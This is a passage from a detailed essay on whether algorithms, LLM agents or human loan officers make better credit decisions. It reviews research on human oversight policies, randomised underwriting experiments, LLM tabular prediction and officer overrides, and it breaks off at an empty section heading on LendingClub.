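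The last argument is about responsibility. The US law on licences for mortgage loan officers does not require an AI loan officer to have one, but according to *Wither AI* (Finkelstein, 2026), other laws and regulators still call for a responsible person. European law restricts solely automated decisions, and data protection authorities there want human involvement to be more than token.

Software can have a large influence on a loan decision even when bankers make it. PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026) describes tools that score companies and draft the loan memo before bankers meet to consider the request, often at banks that have not updated their own rules. The bankers may never learn of a fact that the software left out of the memo.

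### Control the system instead of the single case

Ben Green of the University of Michigan makes the central case against relying on human review. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examines 41 policies and argues that one flaw is their assumption that people can oversee algorithms well, when the evidence suggests they cannot. Reviewers accept bad recommendations without enough scrutiny, and they also reject good ones. It is also odd for an organisation to adopt an algorithm because it expects better judgments than its staff would make, then ask the staff to catch the algorithm's mistakes.

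The second flaw follows from the first. A reviewer who cannot catch errors still makes the algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a faulty tool and defend it by pointing to the person who signs off. When a decision turns out badly, that person takes the blame, and the vendor and the managers who chose the tool can avoid it. On this argument, a weak reviewer may be worse than none, because without one the agency might have to fix or abandon the tool.

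Green writes about governments, but a lender could do the same. Suppose an officer has three minutes to review each refusal and confirms 99 out of 100. If an applicant complains, the lender can say that a person looked at the file. But the officer would have the same confirmation rate whether they carefully checked an excellent model's refusals or confirmed a poor model's refusals without checking them.

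Kak and Green challenge the worldwide spread of policies that rely on human oversight in *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021). Spatola raises a similar worry about recent US proposals that treat a human reviewer as the default safeguard in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026).

Green would shift the main responsibility to institutions. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that any proposed human oversight would work. The public would then review the justification democratically and could refuse approval. This second step is hard to apply to a private lender, which has no electorate. Approval by a financial supervisor would be the nearest equivalent.

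Audits can find errors that are invisible in a single file. If a model estimates a 5% chance of default for each of 1,000 borrowers, about 50 should default. If 100 do, either the model is wrong or conditions have changed. An officer would learn very little from one of those 100 files, since some borrowers default even when every estimate is correct.

The same reasoning applies to discrimination. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes a test of whether a lender earns more profit on loans to one group than to another. A gap can mean that the lender charges one group more than its risk justifies. It might also arise because borrowers in one group shop around more, so the researchers simulated what would happen if every approved applicant took the loan they first requested. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) considers what a regulator should ask to see when auditing a scoring rule too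 complex to inspect in full. It treats each part of the rule as a hidden choice by the lender, and the regulator picks which parts, or which simplified summary, to observe.

Liability is another way to control the system. *Humans Outside the Loop* proposes shifting it from the person who reviews the output to the people outside the loop whose choices shape AI products. Contracts now often protect the companies that build these products. Under the proposal, a developer might have to pay if its agent misread a wire transfer, which would give the developer a reason to test for such errors.

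### The reply to Green

The strongest reply comes from Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), three law professors who disagree among themselves about how far to trust algorithms. In *Humans in the Loop*, they accept that human reviewers are often ineffective, but say that accuracy is only one reason to have them. They identify nine roles for a human reviewer, which in lending might include correcting errors, taking over when the software breaks down, explaining a refusal, treating an applicant with respect and accepting responsibility for the outcome. Evidence that loan officers do not improve accuracy would weaken the case for the first of these roles, but not for most of the others.

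Each role needs different powers. An officer who corrects errors must be able to change the decision. An officer who explains refusals must understand how the model reached them in order to explain them honestly, but does not need the power to reverse them. An officer who is there only to take the blame needs neither. Crootof and colleagues therefore want regulators to state what the person is there to do, and then to regulate the person and the software as one system.

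One of their examples is the software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to accuse claimants of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds, with no human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44% where a person had reviewed the case. This was not an experiment, and the cases people reviewed may have been different to begin with. Even if human review explains the whole difference, the figures partly support both sides, because review reduced the error rate but still left 44% of fraud accusations false, which is poor for a safeguard.

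In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) respond to Green with four conditions for effective oversight. A reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions and the intention to reduce the risk. The officer with three minutes per file probably lacks the knowledge, and an officer who earns a bonus for each approval may lack the intention.

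These replies answer Green's first point better than the second. They show how human review might be made to work, but a lender can still employ a reviewer mainly for appearances, and Crootof and colleagues suspect many reviewers now serve that purpose. Green would also allow human oversight where there is evidence for it, so the two sides are closer than they seem. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes a position between them, treating human oversight as one layer of a larger system for managing risk.

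### What all three views accept

None of the three views would remove people entirely. People choose the training data, set the approval threshold and decide whether to keep using the model. Supporters of automation leave exceptions to staff. Lu wants people to be able to override the algorithm but thinks following it is sensible in most cases. Supporters of all three views also accept that algorithms make mistakes and that a badly placed reviewer can add more.

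A lender can combine the three approaches. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval of a system before use, monitoring while it runs, and human involvement in individual decisions that affect large sums or vulnerable people. The dispute is over which of these a lender should mainly rely on.

### Where they disagree

The most useful evidence on accuracy would come from randomly assigning applications to software or to officers. If software did better even on complex files, where soft information ought to matter most, the case for human decisions would be weaker. Officers doing better on those files, or when the economy changed suddenly, would weaken the case for automation. Those who favour system-wide control care less about which is more accurate on average, but their case would be weaker if models stayed as accurate in use as they had been in testing.

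Overrides need to be judged separately, because a person who predicts worse than a model could still spot its occasional blunders. Suppose an officer turns 20 refusals into approvals on the $10,000 loan. The lender gains $2,400 if two of those borrowers default, but loses $4,400 if three do. Evidence that ordinary reviewers' overrides make money would undermine both Green's first point and the case for full automation. If reviewers lost money even with good training, enough time and a clear explanation of each recommendation, they would be hard to defend as a check on accuracy.

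The three views also differ on discrimination. Supporters of automation argue that it removes an officer's prejudice, but wider gaps between equally risky groups after a lender automates would count against that claim. Supporters of human review argue that a reviewer might notice that a postcode is standing in for race. Evidence that overrides mostly helped applicants from one group would weaken their case. Supporters of audits argue that an audit can compare thousands of outcomes, but they would have to reconsider if audits regularly passed lenders whose reviewers were finding unfair refusals.

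When many lenders use similar models, their decisions are correlated, and an applicant whom one model misjudges may have no other lender to turn to. Supporters of automation could dismiss this problem if lenders' errors turned out to coincide no more than their loan officers' errors used to. Human review would help if officers at different lenders reached different conclusions about the same applicant. If they all followed the model's score, review would not help, and the case for market-wide supervision would be stronger.

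Contestability means that an applicant can learn the reasons for a refusal and challenge them. If software gave true reasons and corrected false records faster than staff did, applicants would have less need of a person. If appeals to an officer fixed many more errors, the case for automation would be weaker. So would the case for relying on audits alone, because accuracy on average does not help an applicant who was wrongly refused. No finding would settle all of the disagreement, since someone who believes that being judged by a machine is degrading would still object if the machine made fewer mistakes.

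Evidence from credit may not apply to equity. A lender sees thousands of repayments and mostly needs to avoid defaults. An investor who puts equal sums into 20 companies doubles the money if 19 fail and one returns 40 times its stake, so missing that company costs more than backing one that fails. Supporters of automation would need to show that a model can pick such companies in advance. If experienced investors could not do this either, the case for relying on their judgment would also be weak. A small fund may never produce enough outcomes for auditors to tell skill from luck.

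## Whether algorithms pick borrowers better than human underwriters

In 2013 a large American car lender began randomly assigning loan applications to either its underwriters or an automated system. About two million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. Jansen and colleagues found that the automated system's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate than the underwriters' loans. This is strong evidence that software can outperform underwriters, but it covers only car loans from one lender.

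The lender bought its loans from car dealers. A dealer sends each application to several lenders and takes the best bid, so this lender usually competed with three to ten others (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams 2020, *Human vs. Machine*, an early draft of the study). Its customers mostly had poor credit and paid around 19% interest. The human underwriters followed guidelines that sorted borrowers into tiers, each with one interest rate. The machine was a fairly simple scoring model that used a regression equation to estimate the risk of default from the borrower's details, and it could not read a letter or phone the borrower.

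Both headline figures are relative. Profit here means the present value of what the lender collected minus the price it paid for the loan, as a share of that price. It averaged 26.4% for the underwriters and 2.7 percentage points more for the machine. The machine's default rate was 1.6 points lower. Many loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers estimated the remaining payments. But the machine's advantage was still 2.5 points among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, so the result does not depend on the estimates.

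### Where the gap came from

Jansen and colleagues measured a borrower's complexity as the likely error in predicting default, which they estimated from loans made in the 15 years before the experiment. The machine's profit advantage grew with complexity. Once they took complexity into account, the advantage hardly changed with the risk of default.

The machine earned 5.3 points more than the underwriters on borrowers with low credit scores and high debts relative to income, and 1.8 points more on those with medium scores and low debts. The published paper describes the two as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans, but the results in the appendix are less clear, since the machine still earned 2.6 points more on borrowers with high scores and low debts.

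These results count against the idea that people are most useful for difficult files. The underwriters even had some soft information that the machine lacked, because dealers sometimes told them about a customer. This information may not have been very reliable, since dealers want to sell the car.

The lender's rules also gave underwriters a reason to make bad loans. When a high-risk borrower wanted a loan of more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge a higher rate. In a conference discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, Sasha Indarte (2021) notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly payment that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter could win more contracts by offering risky borrowers low-rate loans just under the 125% limit.

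Human-underwritten loans bunched just below 125%. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's advantage in defaults within three years was 8 points larger on these loans than on others with similar ratios. Indarte asks whether complex loans are also easier to manipulate. If they are, some of the human underwriters' apparent difficulty with complexity would be a problem of incentives.

The experiment compared an equation with people who worked under coarse price tiers and were paid per contract. A lender could change both conditions without automating the decision. Underwriters who earned a flat salary and could consult the equation might have closed much of the performance gap.

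### Higher profit can come from higher rates

The machine charged an average of 0.44 percentage points more interest than the underwriters did. On a roughly average loan of $17,800 over 69 months, this adds about $4.40 to the monthly payment and $305 in total, or 1.7% of the loan. The higher rate alone could explain up to 1.7 of the 2.7 points of extra profit. The true share is smaller, because many borrowers defaulted or repaid early and because money that arrives later is worth less.

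The lower default rate suggests that the machine also chose better borrowers, since charging more should, if anything, raise defaults. But $305 of extra interest adds as much to the lender's profit as $305 saved on a default, even though it makes the loan more expensive for the borrower. Profit also doesn't measure the harm to people who would have repaid but could not get a loan. Indarte also asks whether competition would erode the lender's advantage once other lenders automate too.

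### Learning from loans that nobody made

Most comparisons between people and algorithms rely on old loan records, which show repayment only for applicants who were funded. This is called the selective labels problem. Suppose 100 applicants have identical files, each showing one bad month. An officer phones them all and funds the 40 who explain it convincingly. Four of those 40 default, and 15 of the 60 refused applicants would have defaulted if funded. A model trained on the lender's records would estimate a default rate of 10% for this kind of file, when the true rate is 19%.

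On the $10,000 loan from earlier, which breaks even at a default rate of 11.8%, the model would approve all 100 applicants and lose $49,200, while the officer made $4,800. Testing the model on past loans would not reveal the mistake, because it predicts the right number of defaults among the 40 loans on record.

Researchers can estimate how some refused applicants would have repaid if a lender assigns applicants to officers at random, or nearly so. Each officer then sees a similar mix of people, but some approve more of them. Suppose a strict officer funds 40 of 100 applicants and four default, while a lenient colleague funds 70 of a similar 100 and 10 default. If those 70 include everyone the strict officer would have funded, the additional 30 borrowers account for six defaults, a rate of 20%, and the strict officer was right to refuse them on these terms. The comparison can't be used to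 estimate how the remaining 30 applicants, whom both officers would refuse, would have repaid, and it fails if the two officers favour different kinds of applicant.

In its experiment, the car lender randomly divided applications between the machine and human underwriters. It could therefore compare profits, which a lender cares about most, without knowing how the refused applicants would have done. Each side made about half of the loans, so the machine did not get its results by refusing far more people.

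The experiment still cannot show how many applicants were wrongly refused. Indarte also points out that the researchers had no data on rejected applicants, which would have let them check whether the two groups started out alike. According to the 2020 draft, the lender sent more applications to the machine towards the end of the experiment, as managers grew more confident in it. The researchers compared loans from the same month, which should limit distortion from this change.

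### What loan officers overlook

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2022) examines in more detail how people fall short, using small-business loan records from a Chinese lender that randomly assigned borrowers to loan officers. The loans averaged about $8,000 and all cost 24% to 25% a year, so officers decided only whether to lend and how much. Liu could see all 70 recorded facts that the officers had about each borrower, including credit history and business accounts.

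In the working-paper version, Liu trained one model to predict repayment and another for each of 28 officers to predict that officer's decisions. In the repayment model, 147 variables were useful. The count exceeds 70 because a fact such as the borrower's industry becomes several yes-or-no variables. The officers used between 25 and 56 variables. They tended to weigh each fact separately, while the repayment model accounted for combinations. For example, education might matter more in some industries than in others.

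Officers also overreacted to striking bad news, such as a large drop in cash flow, by giving these borrowers smaller loans than their risk justified. Liu counted an accounting figure as striking if it fell in the worst 5% among all borrowers. Of those who defaulted, 28.1% had at least one such figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. If one borrower in five defaults overall, a borrower with a striking figure has about a 31% chance of default, against 18% for a borrower without one. Most borrowers with a striking figure would therefore still repay.

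To estimate what these mistakes cost, Liu took the loan sizes that officers had approved each month and reassigned them, giving the largest loans to the borrowers the model ranked safest. No borrower got more than they had asked for. Profit rose by at least 38%, and the interest rate was fixed, so none of the gain came from charging more. But the lender never made these loans, and Liu had to estimate how repayment would change with loan size, so the 38% is less certain than the car lender's 10.2%.

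The officers' one clear strength was their use of soft information, which they could get by phoning borrowers and looking at photographs of the business. The part of their decisions that the recorded facts could not explain helped to predict repayment. They gathered more soft information after seeing a striking figure, so the figures that biased them also led them to ask useful questions.

Soft information can also mislead a tired or distracted officer. In *Making Sense of Soft Information*, Campbell, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2018) studied a large American credit union and found that using soft information led to worse loans when officers were busy. According to MIT Sloan's article on the research, soft information generally improves credit decisions, but officers' limited attention reduces the benefit. It remains unclear whether officers could use what they learn to improve on a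 model's recommendation.

### Language models against scoring models

Liu's model and the car lender's equation were both built from data on how borrowers had repaid. A general LLM has no such training, so the success of that model and equation does not show that an LLM agent would also beat an underwriter.

*When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 credit card customers and compared it with a random forest, a scoring model that combines many decision trees. Claude saw 12 examples with known outcomes, while the random forest trained on 24,000 customers. The random forest ranked customers by risk more accurately, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.72 for Claude.

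The LLM caught 47% of defaulters, compared with 37% for the random forest, because it flagged more people. Nearly half of those it flagged went on to repay, compared with a third of those the random forest flagged. A lender can get the same effect by adjusting the random forest to flag more people. When Datta and Prahallad increased the share of defaulters in its training data, the random forest caught 56% of defaulters.

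*Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (Garnelo and Czarnecki, 2026) tested how well Claude Opus 4.6 could classify new rows of a table from examples, without any tools. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while eight conventional methods stayed level or improved. With 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the most common answer. When one column contained the answer itself, the LLM nearly always found it, even among 60 others, so its trouble was in combining many columns, which is most of what credit scoring involves.

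The LLM had also memorised some well-known datasets, so a good result on a public credit dataset may overstate how well a model would do on a lender's own files.

Garnelo and Czarnecki excluded agents that can run code. Such an agent could fit a random forest to a lender's past loans and use the model's estimates, which would remove the weakness they found. The result matters most for an agent that reads a file and judges the risk itself.

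General models can do well on credit data if they are designed for tables. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 methods on 14 datasets of defaults. TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 had the best average results. Both come already trained on huge numbers of tables, many of them artificial, and a lender can supply its own past loans as examples without retraining the model. Their advantage was largest when there were few loans or few defaults to learn from, which would suit a lender launching a new product.

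None of these studies compared an LLM with a loan officer, so an LLM that loses to a random forest might still beat a person. The best way to find out would be to repeat the car lender's experiment with an LLM agent.

### Letting the language model read and the scoring model score

In two studies, combining an LLM with a scoring model did no better than the scoring model alone. When Datta and Prahallad gave the LLM the random forest's estimate for each customer, its AUC rose to 0.78, about what the random forest achieved alone. Giving the LLM's answers to the random forest made no difference. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* found that combining a scoring model with the best of its three LLMs lowered the AUC from 0.73 to 0.70. The LLMs in both studies were given the same columns as the scoring models, so they had little to add.

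An LLM is more likely to help if it supplies facts that are not yet in the table. It could read an owner's letter and bank statements, then record whether the bad month followed a hospital stay and whether the statements support this. The scoring model would learn from past loans how much such facts matter. Datta and Prahallad suggest that access to text might let an LLM add new information, but they did not test this.

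Facts that the lender can check, such as a hospital bill, are safer for the LLM to extract than personality traits. *Unleashing the power of text for credit default prediction* (2025) describes earlier research that used ChatGPT to infer borrowers' personality traits from their loan descriptions, which is risky now that AI-written applications are common. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* found that longer and more formal descriptions had tended to attract funding, while spelling and grammar mistakes were associated with rejection.

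Extraction also adds a new source of error. If an LLM counts a gift from a relative as income, the scoring model will rate a risky borrower as safer. LLMs still made many mistakes on the mortgage document checks described earlier, so a lender should measure extraction errors before relying on the combined system.

### Small tests of multi-agent systems

*MASCA* (Jajoo, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) divides the whole credit decision among several LLM agents. Separate agents assess income, debt, risk and likely reward before another makes the decision. In the main test, on 200 applicants from a public German dataset, the best version was right 60% of the time, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o alone.

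The paper's precision and recall figures imply that about 66% of the applicants were good risks, so a lender that approved everyone would have been right more often than the agents, even after this improvement. The agents' 60% accuracy also has a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, because the test had only 200 cases. The system used GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, so newer models may do better.

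*CredWise* (Tiwari, 2026) describes a more promising design, in which a conventional scoring model estimates the risk while agents look up the lender's policy and direct questions to the right tool. In tests that were again small, the agents directed 43 of 45 requests correctly, and the search tool ranked the right policy passage first for 26 of 28 questions. Tiwari tried the complete workflow on a single applicant. These tests can show that the parts work, but not that the system would make better loans than an underwriter or than the scoring model alone.

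### When the economy changes

A scoring model predicts that new borrowers will behave like past borrowers with similar records. But in a recession, some people with good records lose their jobs. Suppose a model trained in good years gives each of 100 applicants a 10% chance of default. The lender funds them all and expects to earn $12,000. If a recession raises the default rate to 15%, the lender loses $22,000. The lender might not be able to foresee this loss from the model's AUC.

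There is little evidence on how well lending algorithms perform when the economy changes. The car lender's experiment ran during years when the United States had no recession, so it doesn't show whether the machine or the underwriters would have done better in one. Liu tested the repayment model on loans from the same years as its training data. Baesens and colleagues also tested each method on held-out parts of the same datasets, and they say the new models for tabular data may not fully address the problem of economic cycles.

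Tiwari used a stricter test, training a model on loans from 2007 to 2016 and testing it on loans from 2018. The model's AUC was 0.71. The default rate was 19.7% in the training years, 23.1% in 2017 and 15.8% in 2018, so a lender that relied on the training average would have underestimated defaults in 2017 and overestimated them in 2018. Some of this change may have nothing to do with the economy. Tiwari left out loans that borrowers were still repaying, so the later years probably contain too many loans that ended early.

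People do not necessarily handle changing conditions better than algorithms. The MIT Sloan article lists learning over the credit cycle as something that can distort a loan officer's judgment. But people can change a model before borrowers default, as Fannie Mae did in April 2020. Even an LLM agent that estimates individual risk poorly might help here, for example by noticing that a large local employer is about to close and warning the lender that its scores for that town are out of date.

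The data takes a long time to come in. In the car lender's records, the likelihood of default kept rising until about two years after a loan began. A lender might therefore make another two years of loans with the same model before it could see the full effect of a downturn on one month's loans.

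## Whether a human reviewer improves on the algorithm's recommendation

A lender that uses a scoring model can still let a loan officer override its recommendations. The $10,000 loan from earlier earns $800 if the borrower repays and loses $6,000 if the borrower defaults, so approving it is profitable on average only if the applicant is at least 88.2% likely to repay. Overriding a refusal makes sense only if the applicant meets that threshold, and overriding an approval only if the applicant falls below it. The model's recommendation is already based on the same threshold, so to improve on it, an officer has to know something that is missing from the model's data or spot a mistake in how the model used the data.

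### How much an officer needs to learn

Suppose the model estimates a 20% chance of default and refuses the applicant. The odds of default are 20 to 80, or 0.25, and the loan breaks even at odds of 800 to 6,000, or 0.133. The officer phones the applicant and hears a convincing explanation of a bad month. By Bayes' rule, the officer should divide the odds of default by the ratio of how common such explanations are among people who repay to how common they are among people who default. That ratio would have to be about 1.9 to justify the loan. If the model had estimated a 15% chance of default, a ratio of 1.3 would be enough, but at 50% it would have to be 7.5. A phone call could plausibly justify lending to an applicant whom the model narrowly refused, but it would have to be very informative to justify lending to one with an even chance of default.

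The officer's information also has to be new to the model. Suppose the model has already counted a late payment in estimating a 10% chance of default. Late payments are twice as common among defaulters, so an officer who counts this one again doubles the odds and arrives at 18%. The officer then refuses a loan that was worth $120 to the lender. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mistake among radiologists, who gave AI predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average, although giving them more context did.

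Officers get lopsided feedback on their overrides. If an officer approves someone the model refused and the borrower defaults, the lender sees the $6,000 loss and knows who caused it. If an officer refuses someone the model approved, nobody learns whether that applicant would have repaid. An officer who wants to avoid blame will therefore reverse approvals more readily than refusals, even when this costs the lender money.

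Reviewing also takes time. In the earlier example, the officer phoned 100 applicants about a bad month and funded 40 of them, which made the lender $4,800. If each call cost $40, the lender would keep only $800.

### Giving lenders a slider

Costello and colleagues tested what happens when lenders get more freedom to depart from a model's recommendations. The 428 lenders were suppliers that offered trade credit, which lets business customers pay later. All subscribed to Credit2B, a company whose neural network scored each customer from 0 to 100 and recommended a credit limit. At the end of November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of the lenders a slider for raising or lowering the recommended limit.

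Over the next two months, late payment fell 13% more among customers of the lenders with the slider. Their customers' credit scores from Experian, a separate company, also improved by two to three points more. These lenders moved credit between customers, making many small cuts and fewer large increases, without extending more in total, so their results reflect better choices.

The improvement came from private companies with no accounts on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private companies that used social media. This makes sense, since a supplier that deals with an obscure company every month may know things about it that no database contains. In one comment in Credit2B's files, for example, a customer promised to pay eventually because the supplier had given it 45 days from the start.

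The slider made payment worse where several suppliers competed for the same customer. Suppliers may have knowingly accepted some late payment to win sales, since orders rose 68% more at lenders with the slider. A bank has no goods to sell, so it would have less reason to accept late payment.

The experiment compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, and did not test the algorithm alone. Lenders in both groups could depart from the recommendations, and before the experiment the credit they gave differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. Two months is too short to observe many defaults, so the main measure was whether a bill became up to 30 days overdue. The researchers did not register their planned comparisons in advance, which makes the social media result more likely to be due to chance. Costello also sat on Credit2B's advisory board.

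### When evaluators can see the algorithm's reasons

In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) had people evaluate loan applications with an algorithm. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about the applicant, and either could or could not see the algorithm's rationale. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone, though the size of the benefit varied across the four conditions.

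Tian Lu told ASU News that the algorithm was already highly accurate and that the improvement came from a fairly small number of corrections. Seeing the rationale helped evaluators choose better when to disagree, though it did not make them disagree much more often. They mostly corrected wrongful refusals, without significantly increasing the number of wrongful approvals.

Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse. Suppose an officer reverses refusals on the $10,000 loan, starting with the most obvious mistakes. The first ten applicants each have a 5% chance of default, the next ten have 10% and the ten after that have 20%. On average, the first ten reversals earn the lender $4,600 and the next ten earn $1,200, but the last ten lose $5,600. Continuing from 20 reversals to 30 therefore reduces the lender's total earnings from $5,800 to $200.

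Wang and colleagues found that joint decisions by people and the algorithm improved when people noticed the algorithm contradicting itself. Thinking differently from the algorithm led people to disagree with it more but did not improve the decisions. However, the researchers varied the information and the rationale, not which applications contained contradictions. If contradictions mostly appear where the algorithm is unreliable, ordinary software might be able to find them without a person.

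Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports a related field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. Evaluators made significantly better decisions when they had both a large amount of information and the machine's explanations. This combination also reduced gender bias. The researchers think it prompted evaluators to reconsider their first impressions. Lu and Zhang worked on both experiments, so the two results are not fully independent.

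They suggest leaving borderline applicants to the model and having people look for its mistakes among applicants whose characteristics form no clear pattern. Although a narrow refusal takes the least evidence to reverse, the lender gains little by getting a borderline decision right unless the model's estimate is badly wrong. At a 12% chance of default, the $10,000 loan loses only $16 on average.

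### A lender that brought its officers back

At a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, loan officers decided applications from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system then decided them without human involvement until mid-2023. Since then, newly hired officers have made the final decisions with the AI's advice. Regulators had capped the company's interest rates at 24%, so it could no longer charge risky borrowers more than that, even when the AI's assessment justified a higher rate. Competition was also pushing the company to lend to a wider range of small businesses, for which soft information presumably matters more.

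In *The Value of Man in AI Man* (2026), Chen, Cheng, Dou and Shao examined 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The AI used more than 20,000 variables to recommend whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then assigned each application to an officer at random. The officer met online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who had handled the application, and wrote down the reasons for the decision.

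The officers were more generous than the AI. They approved an average credit limit of 161,846 yuan (about $22,500), compared with the AI's 126,947. They charged 14.5% interest and lent for 25 months, where the AI suggested 18.2% and 17 months. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the borrowers in the sample.

Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' decisions earned 1,044 yuan (about $145) more per loan than the AI's terms would have. The average gain per loan was 0.2% of the amount borrowed, or $21 on $10,000. Officers reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. The estimate leaves out the cost of the officers' time, including time spent meeting people they refused.

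Officers seem to have added value mainly by lending more. Differences in loan amount explained much more of the variation in their contribution than differences in the interest rate or term. After the researchers accounted for all three, reversing a refusal had no separate effect on profit.

### How the researchers estimated the AI's profit

No one could observe what the AI's terms would have earned, so the researchers estimated it by assuming that a borrower with a smaller credit limit would borrow proportionally less. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, the officer approved 200,000 at 13.8%, and the borrower took 100,000. The researchers therefore assumed that the borrower would have taken 50,000 under the AI's limit. On this basis, the AI's terms earn 3,491 yuan and the officer's earn 5,933.

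But the AI's limit would have let the borrower take the full 100,000. At the AI's higher rate, that loan would have earned about 6,982 yuan, and the officer would have cost the lender 1,049 yuan instead of earning it an extra 2,442.

The researchers support their assumption by showing that borrowers took about 0.9 yuan more for each extra yuan of credit limit. This does not prove the assumption, because officers may give larger limits to people who want to borrow more. When the researchers instead assumed that borrowers would take the same amount up to the AI's limit, most of the patterns they had found weakened and some disappeared.

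Miao Liu, whose earlier study found that officers overlook much of the recorded information, discussed the paper and objected most strongly to another assumption, that each borrower is as likely to default on the AI's terms as on the officer's. Suppose the AI recommends lending $5,000, the officer lends $10,000, and the borrower defaults because the repayments are too large. The lender loses $6,000. The calculation assumes a default on the smaller loan too, with a loss of $3,000, so the officer appears to have cost the lender $3,000. If the borrower would have repaid the smaller loan, earning the lender $400, the true cost was $6,400.

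The problem is probably less severe at this lender, which recovers the principal on nearly all its loans. Chen and colleagues also got similar results after excluding the 16% of loans on which a payment was more than ten days late, but this doesn't answer Liu's objection, because those are the loans where an officer's generosity may have caused the late payments.

For applicants the AI refused, the calculation assumes that the lender would otherwise have lent the AI's suggested amount to someone else at the previous month's average rate. It bases that hypothetical borrower's repayments on the real borrower's. Because this does not compare lending with refusing, the study cannot show whether the officers were right to reverse these refusals, even though they make up most of the sample.

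The sample also excludes applicants the officers rejected, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping their records. The company told the researchers that officers rarely refused applicants the AI had approved. Liu wants to see the actual refusal rate, and suggests that it would be a small concern below 5% but a serious one at 20% or 30%. If officers mainly approve people after hearing something favourable, the missing refusals could make soft information look more useful than it is.

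### What made the officers more or less useful

The comparisons between loans are somewhat more reliable than the average gain, because the researchers made the same assumptions about every loan. Liu points out that the comparisons could still be misleading if the errors are larger for some kinds of loan than for others. The table shows how much more or less the officers contributed when each factor was present, scaled to a $10,000 loan.

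| Factor | Share of loans | Change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer noted family support for the borrower | 12.7% | +$46 |
| Officer explained a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15.0% | +$44 |
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25.3% | +$37 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34.3% | +$22 |
| Officer discussed the business's prospects | 14.1% | +$22 |
| Officer and borrower came from the same province | 5.0% | −$100 |
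| Officer had fallen behind colleagues in approvals | 41.1% | −$70 |
| Employee handling the application worked in a remote province | 12.6% | −$60 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | 38.3% | −$147 |
| Officer asked for documents the AI had already processed | 17.6% | −$48 |
| Officer approved the loan close to a public holiday | 5.0% | −$39 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 25.6% | −$23 |

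The first five factors are signs of soft information. In one case, an officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. A scoring model would include the debt but not the reason for it.

Personal ties appear to have made officers too lenient. Loans did worse when the officer came from the same province as the borrower, so favouritism is a more likely explanation than a better understanding of the borrower. Targets also mattered. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen in a meeting room, and officers who had fallen behind had a reason to approve doubtful applicants.

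Chen and colleagues attribute the largest effect to algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output even when it is better than one's own judgment. One officer with over ten years' experience told them that "we have better judgement than the model". The researchers reason that the AI has its greatest advantage with borrowers who have several loans, because these cases are complicated. The company's software also flagged such borrowers, so officers should have deferred to the AI more often.

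This measures aversion only indirectly, because officers may have trusted the AI but misunderstood how the debts fitted together. Requests for documents don't show aversion any more clearly, since an officer might want a bank statement to discuss with the applicant. When the researchers considered all the factors together, the effect of these requests was too small to distinguish from chance.

The evidence on fatigue is weaker still. Peak hours, defined as 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m., are an imperfect measure of fatigue because a person can be alert during them or tired at other times. Both fatigue effects also disappeared when the researchers changed their assumption about how much people would borrow.

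### Paying officers for the quality of their loans

On July 1, 2024, the company started evaluating loan officers by giving equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. Before this, it had not explicitly considered loan quality.

The penalty for coming from the same province as the borrower fell from $157 to $31 on $10,000, and the $31 is too small to distinguish from zero. The remote-province penalty fell from $88 to $20. The value of notes about family support rose from $20 to $79. These changes suggest that better incentives reduce favouritism and make officers take more care with what they learn.

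Other problems got worse. The penalty when borrowers had loans elsewhere rose from $132 to $172, and the peak-hour penalty rose from almost nothing to $60. Officers who expected to be held responsible for a bad loan may have relied more on their own judgment and found the work more tiring. The penalty for falling behind colleagues also rose, which makes sense because half of the evaluation still depended on volume.

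The company made the change for all officers at once, so other events in the second half of 2024 could explain some of these differences. Around the same time, it separated the loan department from the department that finds applicants, which alone might have reduced the pressure to approve people.

### Human checks at LendingClub

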